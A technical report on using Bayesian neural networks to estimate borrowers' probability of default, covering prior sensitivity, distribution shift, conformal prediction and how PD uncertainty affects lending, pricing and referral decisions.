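Suppose a lender starts recording whether applicants have taken a payment holiday, and the entry is zero for every past borrower. The network multiplies this entry by a weight, so the weight has no effect on any PD during training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proved that the posterior for such a weight is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the weight to zero instead.

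For the first applicant who has taken a payment holiday, the PD distribution then depends on a number the lender chose. In the table, the payment-holiday weight adds directly to the log-odds, the records fully determine all the other weights, and the PD without a payment holiday is 2%.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Central 90% of the PD distribution | Mean PD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.9% to 4.4% | 2.2% |
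| 1 | 0.4% to 9.6% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 35% | 7.3% |

A defender of BNNs can answer that point-estimate networks have the same problem, but it is hidden. Setting the weight to zero means assuming that payment holidays make no difference, which is a stronger assumption than any in the table. Since the prior matters most for thin-file applicants, lenders should compute these applicants' PD distributions under several priors and with several numbers of hidden units. If an applicant's range changes as much as in the table, the range mostly reflects the lender's assumptions.

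Izmailov and colleagues showed that such weights can make the predictions themselves less accurate. They sampled an image classifier's posterior with HMC, so the errors did not come from a crude approximation. The BNN was over 5% more accurate than the point-estimate network on ordinary test photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for the point-estimate network.

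Any fixed linear relation among the inputs can cause this problem. The simplest case is an input that is always zero. In loan records, total debt may always equal card debt plus other debt. The network can then shift weight between these three inputs without changing any PD, so the records do not determine how the weight is split. If a new data supplier leaves card debt out of the total, the relation breaks, and the split starts to affect applicants' log-odds.

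As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with a small variance in the directions in which the training data do not vary. This made their BNNs more robust, but it would also narrow the PD distribution for applicants who differ from past borrowers in those directions. The narrower distribution is suitable when the difference arises because a data supplier has changed a definition, but not when the applicant is a new kind of borrower, for whom a wide distribution would be a useful warning.

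Results in other fields are mixed. Researchers have not settled whether approximate Bayesian averaging makes predictions more reliable when the data change, according to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of sleep recordings from rodents. Large comparisons have favoured deep ensembles, and a more accurate posterior does not always make a network more robust.

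### Approximations and unfamiliar applicants

An approximation that covers only one peak of the posterior usually gives ranges that are too narrow. A lender can check for this by running HMC on a small version of the network. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that there is a more basic problem, which is that each common method captures only some sources of variation. For example, a deep ensemble misses the variation due to the choice of loans unless the lender also reweights them.

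Even an accurate posterior may not give a much wider spread for an unusual applicant. Suppose a hidden unit applies the S-shaped function tanh to income times a weight, and the weight is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. At a standardized income of 1, the unit's output lies between 0.66 and 0.83. At an income of 5, far above almost everyone in the records, it lies between 0.999 and 1. The uncertainty about this weight therefore has almost no effect on the output where the lender has almost no data. Uncertainty about the weights after the hidden unit still contributes to the spread, but its contribution stops growing with income.

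*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble on three tabular datasets shifted towards the tails. BatchEnsemble is a kind of ensemble that uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. Parameter uncertainty rose substantially on speech-sound data, but only slightly or not at all on census income data and breast cancer data. Of the three datasets, the income data most closely resemble a loan application.

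Fortini and colleagues' method for extracting a PD distribution from TabPFN has an extreme form of this weakness. If no past case is relevant to the applicant, the PD never changes as the cases arrive, and the formula gives a variance of zero.

The spread can still be useful for comparing applicants. In the image benchmark of *probly*, deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at recognizing pictures unlike any in the training data. But a single network did about as well as most of the other methods at identifying which ordinary pictures it was likely to get wrong. A lender can also measure how far an applicant is from the nearest past borrowers without using a posterior. This would flag the applicant with an income of 5 whose range is too narrow.

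### Wrong models

A posterior describes which weights fit best, assuming that some set of weights is correct. If none is, more data can narrow the range around a wrong PD. Suppose half of a group have steady contracts and a PD of 2%, and the other half do not and have a PD of 4%. The lender records who has a steady contract, but its model is too simple to use this and gives everyone the same PD. With 3 defaults among 100 borrowers and a uniform prior, the 90% range is 1.4% to 7.5%, which contains both true PDs. With 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, the range narrows to 2.7% to 3.3%, which excludes every borrower's true PD.

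Neural networks can represent almost any pattern, but Jiménez and colleagues argue that weight decay and limited data still bias them towards simple ones. They trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that was steep and almost free of noise on one side. The networks all missed the steep part in the same way, so their predictions differed very little. The ensemble's estimate of parameter uncertainty was therefore low there, and the misfit was counted as chance variation. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no spread of this kind can include the model's bias, because measuring that bias would require the true probabilities.

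This is correct for individual borrowers, but a lender can often detect bias in groups. In the contracts example, a lender that compared default rates for the two halves would see the error once each half had a few dozen defaults. It would still miss a bias that affects only a few thin-file borrowers.

### Young loans and changing economies

Loan records can also be misleading about recent loans. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, studied 4.2 million mortgages, many of which had not had time to default. Classifiers that counted every loan that had not yet defaulted as good underestimated the default rates of the six youngest yearly cohorts, with a median error of 59% to 66%.

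These classifiers gave point estimates, but a BNN trained on the same records would be equally wrong and would also produce a narrow range. Suppose 2% of 100,000 recent borrowers will default within seven years, and 40% of those defaults have happened so far. The records contain 800 defaults, which gives a 90% range of 0.75% to 0.85% for the default rate, well below the true 2%.

Yin and colleagues correct for this by using older cohorts to estimate what share of defaults normally arrives by a given age. In the example, dividing 0.8% by that share, 0.4, gives the correct 2%. On the mortgages, the correction cut the error of the predicted cohort rates by 18% to 42% during the crisis years of 2006 to 2012, and by more than half after 2012. The correction assumes that new cohorts default at the same speed as old ones. In one of their calculations, a lender two years into a seven-year period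 needs 58 times as much data for the same precision if the speed is unknown, so with the same amount of data the standard deviation should be 7.6 times as large. But estimating a separate speed for each cohort brought no significant gain on any of their four datasets.

A change in the economy is harder to correct for. Default rates in the mortgage data changed tenfold during the 2008 crisis. A rise from 2% to 20% adds 2.5 to the log-odds, which is more than eight standard deviations for the well-documented applicant, whose $s$ is 0.3. The posterior is narrow because the data include thousands of similar people, but they all borrowed under past economic conditions.

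A BNN can include unemployment or house prices among its inputs. If the records cover only one recession, the weights on these inputs should remain uncertain, and the PD distribution for a recession should be wide. But to use these inputs, the lender also needs a forecast of the economy, with its own uncertainty. Without one, the PD distribution applies only if conditions stay roughly as they were.

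Researchers have done little to test this on loans. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites only a small literature on changing data in credit scoring, much of it about LendingClub loans. Nayak proposed a BNN partly to reduce overconfident errors when conditions change. But the test on later loan applications measured only the mean PDs, so it does not show whether the distributions widened when they should have.

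### Can more data reduce parameter uncertainty?

Many papers define parameter uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

Young's proof uses an artificial example that is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose a lender has lent only to salaried people. Freelancers have a PD of either 1% or 9%, both equally plausible, and salaried borrowers' repayments carry no information about which is correct. The mutual information for a freelance applicant is 0.019, and adding a million salaried borrowers would not change it. But 100 loans to freelancers would nearly settle which PD is correct, because they would produce about one default if it is 1% and about nine if it is 9%.

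Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. More data of the same kind can even increase uncertainty. In one simulation, the records contained no information about which of two rules applied outside their range, and parameter uncertainty about a case there rose by a quarter as the number of records grew from 2 to 32.

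Having no information about freelancers is an extreme assumption, and Young also analyses records that include a few relevant cases. The uncertainty then shrinks, but the smaller the share of relevant cases, the more records are needed to reduce it. If one loan in 10,000 went to a newly arrived freelancer, 100,000 records would contain only ten such loans. Young concedes that few researchers would defend the definition if it referred only to more data of the same kind, but objects that many methods still rely on it, for example by collecting more of the usual data when uncertainty is high.

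Young's results on ensembles matter more in practice. Eight networks were trained to predict an outcome whose probability was either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. The correct mutual information was 0.368, but the estimate from the networks' disagreement was 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 by the end. The networks agreed because each had learned to predict 50%, the best available prediction. The underlying theorem applies to networks trained on many artificial datasets, such as TabPFN. Several pretrained tabular networks may therefore agree on an applicant's PD even when it is very uncertain.

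Young found a different failure in models with more weights than records. Their disagreement depended on the size of their random starting weights, and doubling that size quadrupled the variance. Sampling from the posterior avoids both failures if the prior is reasonable and includes the true possibilities.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the weights remain uncertain although the predictions do not. Suppose one hidden unit with input and output weights of 1 describes the borrowers perfectly, but the network has two units. If each unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, the network can use input and output weights of 0.6 in one unit and 0.8 in the other. Their contributions are $0.6^2=0.36$ and $0.8^2=0.64$ of the original, which add up to 1. Many other splits work equally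 well, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. Every split gives each applicant the same PD, so this uncertainty does not affect lending. A lender should therefore judge uncertainty by the spread of the PDs, not the weights.

Other critics reject the division into two kinds altogether. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes popular definitions that contradict each other. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that two categories cannot express all the quantities researchers care about. Common measures such as mutual information can be poor estimates of what they are supposed to measure, but the paper explains how they can still help in choosing which data to collect.

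The dispute matters to a lender when making that choice. A BNN's posterior can show which loans would narrow a wide PD distribution, which the distribution alone cannot show. In the earlier example with weights for income and credit limit, there was zero covariance between the log-odds of an applicant who was high on both and the log-odds of an applicant with a high income and a low limit. Under the normal approximation, more loans to the first type of applicant would leave the second applicant's $s$ at 1. A hundred loans to people with a high income and a low limit, at a PD of 3%, would reduce it to 0.5. This calculation uses the same posterior as the PD distribution, so its accuracy also depends on the model and the prior.

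### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that requires neither a prior nor a correct model. For each applicant it returns a set of possible outcomes, and the set contains the actual outcome with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. The method works with any classifier, including a BNN. A common version has three steps:

1. Set aside 999 past loans and give each one a score for how surprising its outcome was. The score is the stated PD if the borrower repaid and one minus the PD if the borrower defaulted.
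2. Sort the scores and take the 990th lowest as the limit.
3. For a new applicant, include each outcome whose score would be no higher than the limit.

Suppose 20 of the 999 borrowers defaulted and all the stated PDs were below 50%. The defaulters then have the 20 highest scores, and the limit comes from the defaulter with the 11th-highest PD of the 20. If that PD was 4%, applicants with a PD of 4% or more get the set "repay or default", and everyone else gets "repay". The well-documented and thin-file applicants, with mean PDs of 2.1% and 3.1%, both get "repay", because the set depends only on whether the PD reaches the cut-off and not on how uncertain it is.

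If the guarantee is weakened to 90%, the limit is the 900th-lowest score, which might be a PD of 5%. An applicant with a PD of 8% then gets an empty set, because both outcomes score above the limit. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to the average over all applicants, 98% of whom repay. It also requires new applicants to come from the same population as the loans set aside, so it can fail in a recession.

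A lender would prefer a range for the PD with the same kind of guarantee. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that such a range cannot become precise, however many loans the lender has. If every borrower had a PD of 2%, a range guaranteed to contain the PD for 90% of applicants would have to be at least 10 percentage points wide on average, and a range guaranteed for 95% would have to be at least 20.

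When the inputs include continuous quantities such as income, no two borrowers have exactly the same data. The records then cannot distinguish a population in which everyone has a 2% probability of default from one in which 2% of borrowers are certain to default and the rest are certain to repay. A range for a borrower's probability of default that is valid in both cases must often include 0 or 100%.

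A BNN gives narrower ranges because it assumes that borrowers with similar data have similar PDs. This is reasonable for most borrowers, but the model determines which borrowers count as similar. A lender that does not want to rely on this assumption can sort borrowers into rating grades and compute a range for each grade's average PD, which assumes little more than that borrowers default independently. But a thin-file borrower's PD may be far from the grade's average.

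## When the distribution changes the decision to lend

Suppose a lender trusts its PD distributions and has to approve or decline an applicant today. For the simplest kind of loan, the expected profit depends only on the mean PD. The spread also matters when profit is not a linear function of the PD, for example because the loan runs for several years or the lender can withdraw the credit.

### One loan over one period

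Let the lender gain $g$ if the borrower repays and lose $\ell$ if the borrower defaults. The first line below gives the expected profit for a known PD, and the second averages it over the PD distribution:

$$\text{profit}(p)=(1-p)\,g-p\,\ell=g-(g+\ell)\,p$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}(p)]=g-(g+\ell)\,\bar p$$

Only the mean PD, $\bar p$, is left. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) uses the same linear relationship between losses and default probabilities to choose an approval threshold. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, which uses nuclear power plant failures as an example, Howard (1988) concluded more generally that anyone who must decide without further information should use the mean of the distribution, not its median.

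A lender that declines an applicant gives up whatever profit the loan would have earned on average. Some writers on credit still treat a wide interval as a reason for caution in itself. *Propensity-to-Pay* suggests that a decision-making system may do well not to act when a prediction is very uncertain, and for a lender, not acting means declining the applicant.

If a €10,000 loan earns €150 when repaid and loses €6,000 on default, the lender breaks even at a PD of 150/6,150, or 2.44%. One applicant has a plug-in PD of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 in the log-odds, which gives a 90% range of 0.2% to 5.0% and a mean PD of 1.6%. Another has a known PD of 2.2%. The first applicant's range extends to twice the break-even PD, yet that loan has an expected profit of €52, compared with €15 for the second.

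In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) concluded from this kind of reasoning that describing the uncertainty about a probability is not worth the effort if the final decision has to rest on present information. That goes slightly too far for a BNN, because the lender has to average over the distribution to get the mean PD. But once the lender has the mean, showing the interval to whoever approves the loan adds nothing to this decision.

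The proof assumes that the loss on default doesn't vary with the PD. Suppose an applicant has either a PD of 1% and a loss of €4,000 or a PD of 5.2% and a loss of €8,000, with equal probability. Multiplying the two averages, 3.1% and €6,000, gives an expected loss of €186, but the correct figure is €228. The mean PD still works if the lender multiplies it by the average loss among those who default, which is €7,355 here because riskier borrowers make up more of the defaulters.

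### When the mean and plug-in PDs disagree

A lender with a point-estimate network would approve both of the report's running examples, the well-documented applicant and the thin-file applicant, because both have a plug-in PD of 2%. Averaging over the posterior changes one of the decisions:

| | Well-documented applicant | Thin-file applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in PD | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Expected profit at the plug-in PD | +€27 | +€27 |
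| Mean PD | 2.09% | 3.11% |
| Expected profit at the mean PD | +€22 | −€41 |

The plug-in PD is the median of the PD distribution when the log-odds are normally distributed, so a lender that relies on it makes the substitution Howard warned against.

MacKay remarked that averaging leaves yes-or-no decisions unchanged unless the two kinds of error have unequal costs. In lending they are very unequal. Here a missed defaulter costs €6,000 and turning away a good customer costs €150, so the cut-off is a 2.44% probability of default. Averaging never moves a probability across 50%, but it can move one across this much lower cut-off and so change the decision to lend.

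Switching from the plug-in PD to the mean PD changes the decision only for applicants already close to that cut-off. With a log-odds standard deviation of 1, the decision changes for plug-in PDs between 1.55% and 2.44%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the range is only 2.34% to 2.44%. If the margin were €300, as in the first section's example, the cut-off would be 4.8% and the lender would approve both applicants using either PD.

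These bands also explain why a rule against wide intervals can appear to work. For a given plug-in PD, a wider distribution of this shape has a higher mean, so a lender that penalizes spread partly corrects for using the plug-in PD instead of the mean PD. If a lender already uses the mean PD, adding the same penalty counts the uncertainty twice.

The decision to decline the thin-file applicant is fragile, though. For a comparable record of one default among 50 borrowers, different priors give an exact mean PD from 2.0% to 3.8% and an expected profit from +€27 to −€87, so a lender who compares them learns mainly that the decision depends on the prior.

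### Setting the interest rate

The lender could charge the thin-file applicant more instead of declining the loan. The break-even charge $g$ solves $(1-\bar p)\,g=\bar p\,\ell$, so $g=\ell\bar p/(1-\bar p)$, which again depends only on the mean PD. It is €128 for the well-documented applicant and €193 for the thin-file one.

To find the break-even charge, the lender has to average the profits over the PDs drawn from the posterior and then solve for the charge. Computing a charge for each PD and averaging the charges gives the wrong answer, because the charge is a curved function of the PD. For the thin-file applicant, this method gives €202, which is €9 too much.

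A higher interest rate can raise the mean PD by straining borrowers' budgets or driving away safer applicants. The lender then needs the mean PD at each rate it might offer, but for a one-period loan it still does not need the spread of the PD distribution.

### Risk aversion and limited capital

For one loan with two outcomes, ordinary risk aversion alone does not make a lender care about the spread. Economists represent risk aversion by a utility function $U$ under which a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. The expected utility is $(1-p)\,U(\text{repaid})+p\,U(\text{default})$, which is still linear in $p$, so only the mean of $p$ matters.

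Risk aversion lowers the cut-off. If a lender has €20,000 of capital and its utility is the logarithm of that capital, the cut-off falls from a PD of 2.44% to 2.05%, so the well-documented applicant, with a mean PD of 2.09%, now fails too. With €1 million of capital, the cut-off is 2.43%, almost the same as for a risk-neutral lender.

Lenders with limited capital often look at expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. Van Oosten and Wang (2026) show in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* that averaging this measure over possible models can make the risk look lower when the model is uncertain. If the PD on the €10,000 loan is known to be 5%, the worst 5% of outcomes are all defaults, and the expected shortfall at that level is €6,000. If the PD is either 1% or 9% with equal probability, the expected shortfall is €1,080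 or €6,000, which averages to €3,540. The borrower with the uncertain PD appears much safer, although the overall probability of default is 5% for both. Averaging the PDs first and then computing the shortfall gives €6,000, as it should.

The spread matters once a lender makes two loans that share the same uncertainty. According to Howard, the probability of a given number of events in $n$ trials depends on the first $n$ moments of the distribution, which are the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$. With one loan, only the mean matters, but with two, the average of $p^2$ also matters, and it rises with the spread.

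Suppose the lender has €10,000 of capital, enough to survive one default but not two. If two applicants each have a known PD of 3.1%, the probability that both default is 0.10%. If they are thin-file applicants who share the same unknown PD, with a mean of 3.1%, the probability is 0.22%. The expected profit is the same in both cases, but the shared uncertainty more than doubles the risk of ruin. One default is also evidence that the shared PD is high, so it raises the second borrower's default probability from 3.1% to 7.0%. A later section extends this to whole portfolios.

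### Loans over several years

A single borrower can produce the same effect over time. If the thin-file applicant's annual PD, $p$, is unknown but constant, the probability of at least one default in five years is the average of $1-(1-p)^5$ over the distribution of $p$, which is 13.6%. Putting the mean PD into the formula gives 14.6%, and the plug-in PD gives 9.6%.

The correct figure is lower than 14.6% because risky borrowers tend to default early. Those still paying after a few years are more likely to have had low PDs all along. For a borrower who has paid so far, the probability of default in the coming year therefore falls from 3.1% in the first year to 2.7% in the fifth.

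This can reverse a lending decision. For example, an interest-only loan of €10,000 might earn a margin of €185 for each year the borrower pays and lose €6,000 on default. Ignoring discounting, such a loan to the thin-file applicant has an expected loss of €7 over one year but an expected profit of €29 over five. A lender that applied the mean PD to every year would calculate an expected five-year loss of €34 and decline the loan.

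Here a wider distribution makes the applicant more attractive at the same mean PD, contrary to the usual intuition about intervals. Mosleh and Bier (1996) state in *Uncertainty About Probability* that uncertainty about a probability can matter whenever the expected value is nonlinear in that probability. This general condition does not determine whether the uncertainty helps or hurts.

The example depends on the PD staying constant. If the borrower's PD varied independently from year to year around a mean of 3.1%, the five-year figure would be 14.6% after all. Early repayment can also undo the gain, because borrowers who turn out to be safe may refinance with a cheaper lender after two years, leaving the first lender with the riskier ones.

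### Credit that the lender can withdraw

With a credit line, the lender can decide again after seeing how the customer pays. Bierman and Hausman (1970), in *The Credit Granting Decision*, showed that a single-period analysis ignores important future benefits of granting credit. In their multi-period model, the lender revises the probability of being paid as it gains experience, and in a later version it also chooses how much credit to offer. Dirickx and Wakeman (1976), in *An Extension of the Bierman-Hausman Model for Credit Granting*, removed the requirement that the relationship end as soon as the customer fails to pay.

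For example, two customers each want a €10,000 line for two years. The lender earns a margin of €150 a year on each line and loses €6,000 if the customer defaults. The first customer has a known PD of 2.6% a year. The second has a PD of either 1% or 4.2%, equally likely, so the mean is also 2.6%. Each line has an expected net loss of €10 in the first year.

Suppose customers with a PD of 1% have a 10% chance of paying a bill late in the first year, while those with a PD of 4.2% have a 60% chance. A late payment raises the second customer's mean PD to 3.7%, and the lender cuts the line. If the customer pays every bill on time, the mean PD falls to 2.0% and the lender keeps the line open. The second year, weighted by the chance of reaching it without a late payment, adds €19 in expected profit, so the line as a whole has an expected profit of €9. If the lender could not cut the line, it would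 expect to lose €18.

A late payment by the first customer doesn't change the lender's estimate of the PD, so the option to cut the credit line is worthless and the lender should decline. The customer with the uncertain PD is the better prospect because the lender can keep the line open if the PD turns out to be low and cut it to limit losses if the PD turns out to be high. This advantage shrinks if customers in difficulty draw the rest of their line before the lender reacts.

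### Ambiguity aversion

Everything so far assumes that a lender should treat an average over uncertain PDs like a PD it knows. Many people do not reason this way about probabilities. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) presents Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". The first choice implies that black is more probable than red, and the second implies the reverse.

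Economists call uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity", and a dislike of it "ambiguity aversion". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in a survey chapter, describe the many theories that make room for it. Two are easy to apply to a loan:

- Maxmin expected utility, due to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, judges each option by the worst probability in a plausible set.
- Smooth ambiguity aversion, due to Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, computes the expected profit under each PD, passes it through a concave function $\phi$ that weighs bad results more heavily, and then averages.

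*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the smooth version as a less extreme form of maxmin. An applicant for the loan that earns €150 might have a PD of either 0.2% or 4.2%, with equal probability. The expected profit is €138 at the lower PD and −€108 at the higher, for an average of €15. A maxmin lender values the loan at −€108 and a lender with $\phi(x)=-e^{-x/400}$ values it at −€4, so both decline. Both would approve an applicant with a known PD of 2.2%, whose expected profit is also €15.

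The maxmin rule's result depends heavily on which PDs the lender counts as plausible. With the 90% ranges from the running example, the worst case is −€438 for the thin-file applicant and −€49 for the well-documented one, so the lender would decline both. Van Oosten and Wang separate ranges like these, which are built to contain the PD with a stated probability, from the interval used for a worst-case decision, which should depend on how averse the lender is to ambiguity.

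There is modest evidence that people and banks dislike this kind of uncertainty. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money between three assets, two of which paid off with unknown probabilities. They found mild ambiguity aversion on average. A model with ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43% of the participants, while a model with a single set of probabilities better explained those of 45%.

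*Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Credit Supply* (Vansteenberghe, 2025) combines a theoretical model with data on individual French loans. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the measures of uncertainty and asymmetry in banks' inflation forecasts raised average borrowing costs by more than 0.1 percentage points, or €10 a year on a €10,000 loan. This uncertainty is about inflation, which affects profits nonlinearly, so the result does not show that banks charge for uncertainty about a borrower's PD.

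The best argument that a lender *should* penalize ambiguity is that a posterior is partly subjective. *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) objects that plain averaging treats such beliefs like a known probability distribution. The objection fits thin-file applicants, whose mean PD depends heavily on the prior. Under smooth ambiguity aversion, the penalty would also shrink as data accumulated and the distribution narrowed.

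Defenders of expected utility reply that ambiguity aversion leads to choices that are hard to justify. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show this with the same urn. A maxmin bettor prefers "red or yellow", which wins with a probability of two thirds, to "black or yellow", which might win with a probability of only one third. Suppose the bettor will learn whether the ball is yellow and may then switch between red and black. If it is not yellow, the probability of red could be zero, while that of black is at least one third, so the bettor switches to black. This amounts to the "black or yellow" bet, which the bettor liked less at the start. A bettor who foresees this would pay not to receive the information. A lender that reasoned the same way would refuse a free credit report on the applicants it knows least about.

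They also cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy that included two-stage lotteries, in which a first draw determines the odds of a second. Of the participants who combined the two stages correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who did not were averse to it. Averaging PDs over a posterior is the same calculation, so the aversion may often come from not doing that calculation.

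On this view, a lender that doubts its prior should average over several priors, or correct the mean PD if it suspects a bias in one direction. This seems better than a penalty for width when the lender must decide now on a one-period loan. A penalty also causes social harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that past discrimination and under-representation may leave some groups with incomplete credit histories, so a threshold on uncertainty is likely to flag them disproportionately. Using the mean PD does not remove that problem, since the lender also declined the thin-file applicant on that basis, but it avoids penalizing the applicant again for the same thin record.

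Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept one good reason for caution, which is that the other side may know more. Suppose that rival lenders know every applicant's true PD and attract half of those whose PD is below the 2.44% break-even point. Among the thin-file applicants who remain, the mean PD rises from 3.1% to 3.9%. Among the well-documented ones, it rises only from 2.1% to 2.3%, because their PDs vary less and rivals have less to gain from knowing them. The spread of PDs therefore affects the decision even for a one-year loan, but the lender can account for it by using the mean PD of the applicants who would accept its offer, which requires no preference for certainty.

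## Referral, further information and trial loans

The PD distribution is useful to a lender that can look further into an application before deciding, even on a one-year loan. It shows how likely new information is to change the decision, and how much money the change would be worth. It also helps a lender decide whether to make some loans partly to gain information about later applicants.

### The value of knowing the PD

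The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay for it. If the information is the applicant's true PD, its value is

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{profit}(p),\,0)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}(p)],\,0\big)$$

The first term is the expected profit of a lender that learns the PD and then approves only if the loan is profitable. The second is the expected profit of a lender that decides now. The zeros are the profit from declining.

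Draws from the posterior can be used to estimate the lender's expected profit with and without further information. The loan in the previous section earns €150 or loses €6,000, so it breaks even at a PD of 2.44%. The five networks drawn earlier gave the thin-file applicant PDs of 0.5%, 1.2%, 2.0%, 3.2% and 6.9%, which correspond to expected profits of €119, €76, €27, −€47 and −€274. The average is −€20, so the lender declines. If the lender knew which network was right, it would approve the loan in the first three cases and earn an average of €44 across all five. Using the full PD distribution instead of the five draws also gives €44.

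The table adds a high-risk applicant with a plug-in PD of 15% and the same log-odds standard deviation of 1 as the thin-file applicant.

| | Well-documented | Thin-file | High-risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central 90% of the PD distribution | 1.2% to 3.2% | 0.4% to 9.6% | 3.3% to 48% |
| Decision now | Approve | Decline | Decline |
| Chance that the true PD would reverse it | 25% | 58% | 2.5% |
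| Average gain from a reversal | €30 | €75 | €41 |
| Value of knowing the PD | €8 | €44 | €1 |

The high-risk applicant has by far the widest interval but should not be referred, because nearly all of the interval lies above the break-even PD and the lender would decline whatever it learned. The thin-file applicant's PD is more likely to be below the break-even point than above it. The lender declines only because it would lose much more if the PD is above that point than it would earn if the PD is below it. This applicant is therefore the best candidate for referral.

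No real check reveals the true PD, so €44 is an upper limit on the value of a check. A check that cut the standard deviation of the thin-file applicant's log-odds from 1 to 0.5 would be worth €36. Referral to an underwriter who sees the same data as the network and has no further insight is worth nothing, however uncertain the network is.

Suppose a check costs €20 and reveals the PD. For applicants with a standard deviation of 1, the lender should pay for the check if the plug-in PD is between about 0.9% and 3.8%. It should approve applicants below that range and decline those above it, in both cases without checking. For applicants with a standard deviation of 0.3, the check is worth at most €17, at the break-even point, so the lender should never pay for it. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that practitioners need more guidance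 on setting the two thresholds between which a system hands cases to people. In lending, the profit formula gives these thresholds, but they depend on the applicant's standard deviation.

### A rule for abstaining

Computer scientists study a similar problem called the "reject option", in which a model can abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. Chow's 1970 rule abstains when the expected loss of the best prediction exceeds that penalty. The expected loss includes the randomness of default itself, so the rule can refer an applicant even when the PD is known exactly and there is nothing left to learn.

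Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, replace the expected loss with the expected regret. For a loss function $\ell$, the regret is

$$R(\mathbf{x})=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(t,d)-\ell(t,d^*(\mathbf{w}))\big]$$

Here $t$ is the outcome, $d$ is the best decision given the mean PD, and $d^*(\mathbf{w})$ is the best decision for someone who knows the true weights. The average runs over the posterior and the outcomes. The model abstains when $R(\mathbf{x})$ exceeds $\delta$, the cost of abstaining. Franc and Paplham prove that this rule minimizes the total of regret and abstention costs.

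The loss function determines which applicants the rule refers. With squared error, the regret is the variance of the PD, and with cross-entropy it is the mutual information. The high-risk applicant's PD has about 16 times the variance of the thin-file applicant's, so a rule based on squared error would refer the high-risk applicant first. If the loss counts wrong predictions, the regret is close to zero for the thin-file applicant, whose PD is almost certainly below 50%. If the loss is based on the lender's profits and losses, the regret is the value of knowing the PD, which is €44 for the thin-file applicant and €1 for the high-risk one. A lender should therefore state the loss in money before it sets a limit on uncertainty.

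The cost $\delta$ also has to include the cost of mistakes that remain after a review. If a check costs €20 and halves the standard deviation, €8 of the thin-file applicant's €44 regret remains. The full cost is then €28, which is less than €44, so referral is still worthwhile.

Franc and Paplham tested the regret rule only on simulated data. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew a random cubic curve, generated noisy points from it, and compared three rules for withholding predictions, based respectively on the noise estimated from the best-fitting curve, total uncertainty, and regret. The regret rule left the least regret among the accepted cases at every training set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well with few training points, when most of it was parameter uncertainty, but no better than noise alone with many. The test favoured the regret rule because the model was correct, the posterior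 was exact, and the score was the quantity the rule minimizes, none of which a lender with an approximate posterior can count on.

### Evidence from practice

The closest field study, *Propensity-to-Pay*, concerns energy bills. It trained a BNN with 1,024 hidden units on about four million bills from a utility in Queensland and tested it on the most recent million. For each bill, the program drew 100 sets of weights and used the median probability to predict whether the customer would pay on time. The study proposes sorting customers into three groups: those who will pay, those who will not, and a "not sure" group, for which the company would weigh costs and benefits before acting.

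The study does not report how many customers fell into the "not sure" group or whether setting them aside reduced errors. The BNN's 65.7% accuracy covers every bill in the test set, including any it would have left undecided. An ordinary network reached 65.5% and XGBoost 68.4%. The only evidence for the uncertainty estimates is four example customers. In one comparison, the study describes the BNN as more certain about a customer whose log-probabilities ran from −50 to 0 than about one whose ran from −160 to 0. As probabilities, both ranges run from practically 0 to 100%, so the difference should not affect what the company does.

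Very few published studies appear to measure a lender's profit or errors after a BNN refers applicants whose predictions are uncertain. However, *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, found that practitioners used judgment based on their own experience when credit models failed to perform as claimed, and that this discretion makes it harder to establish how accurate the models are.

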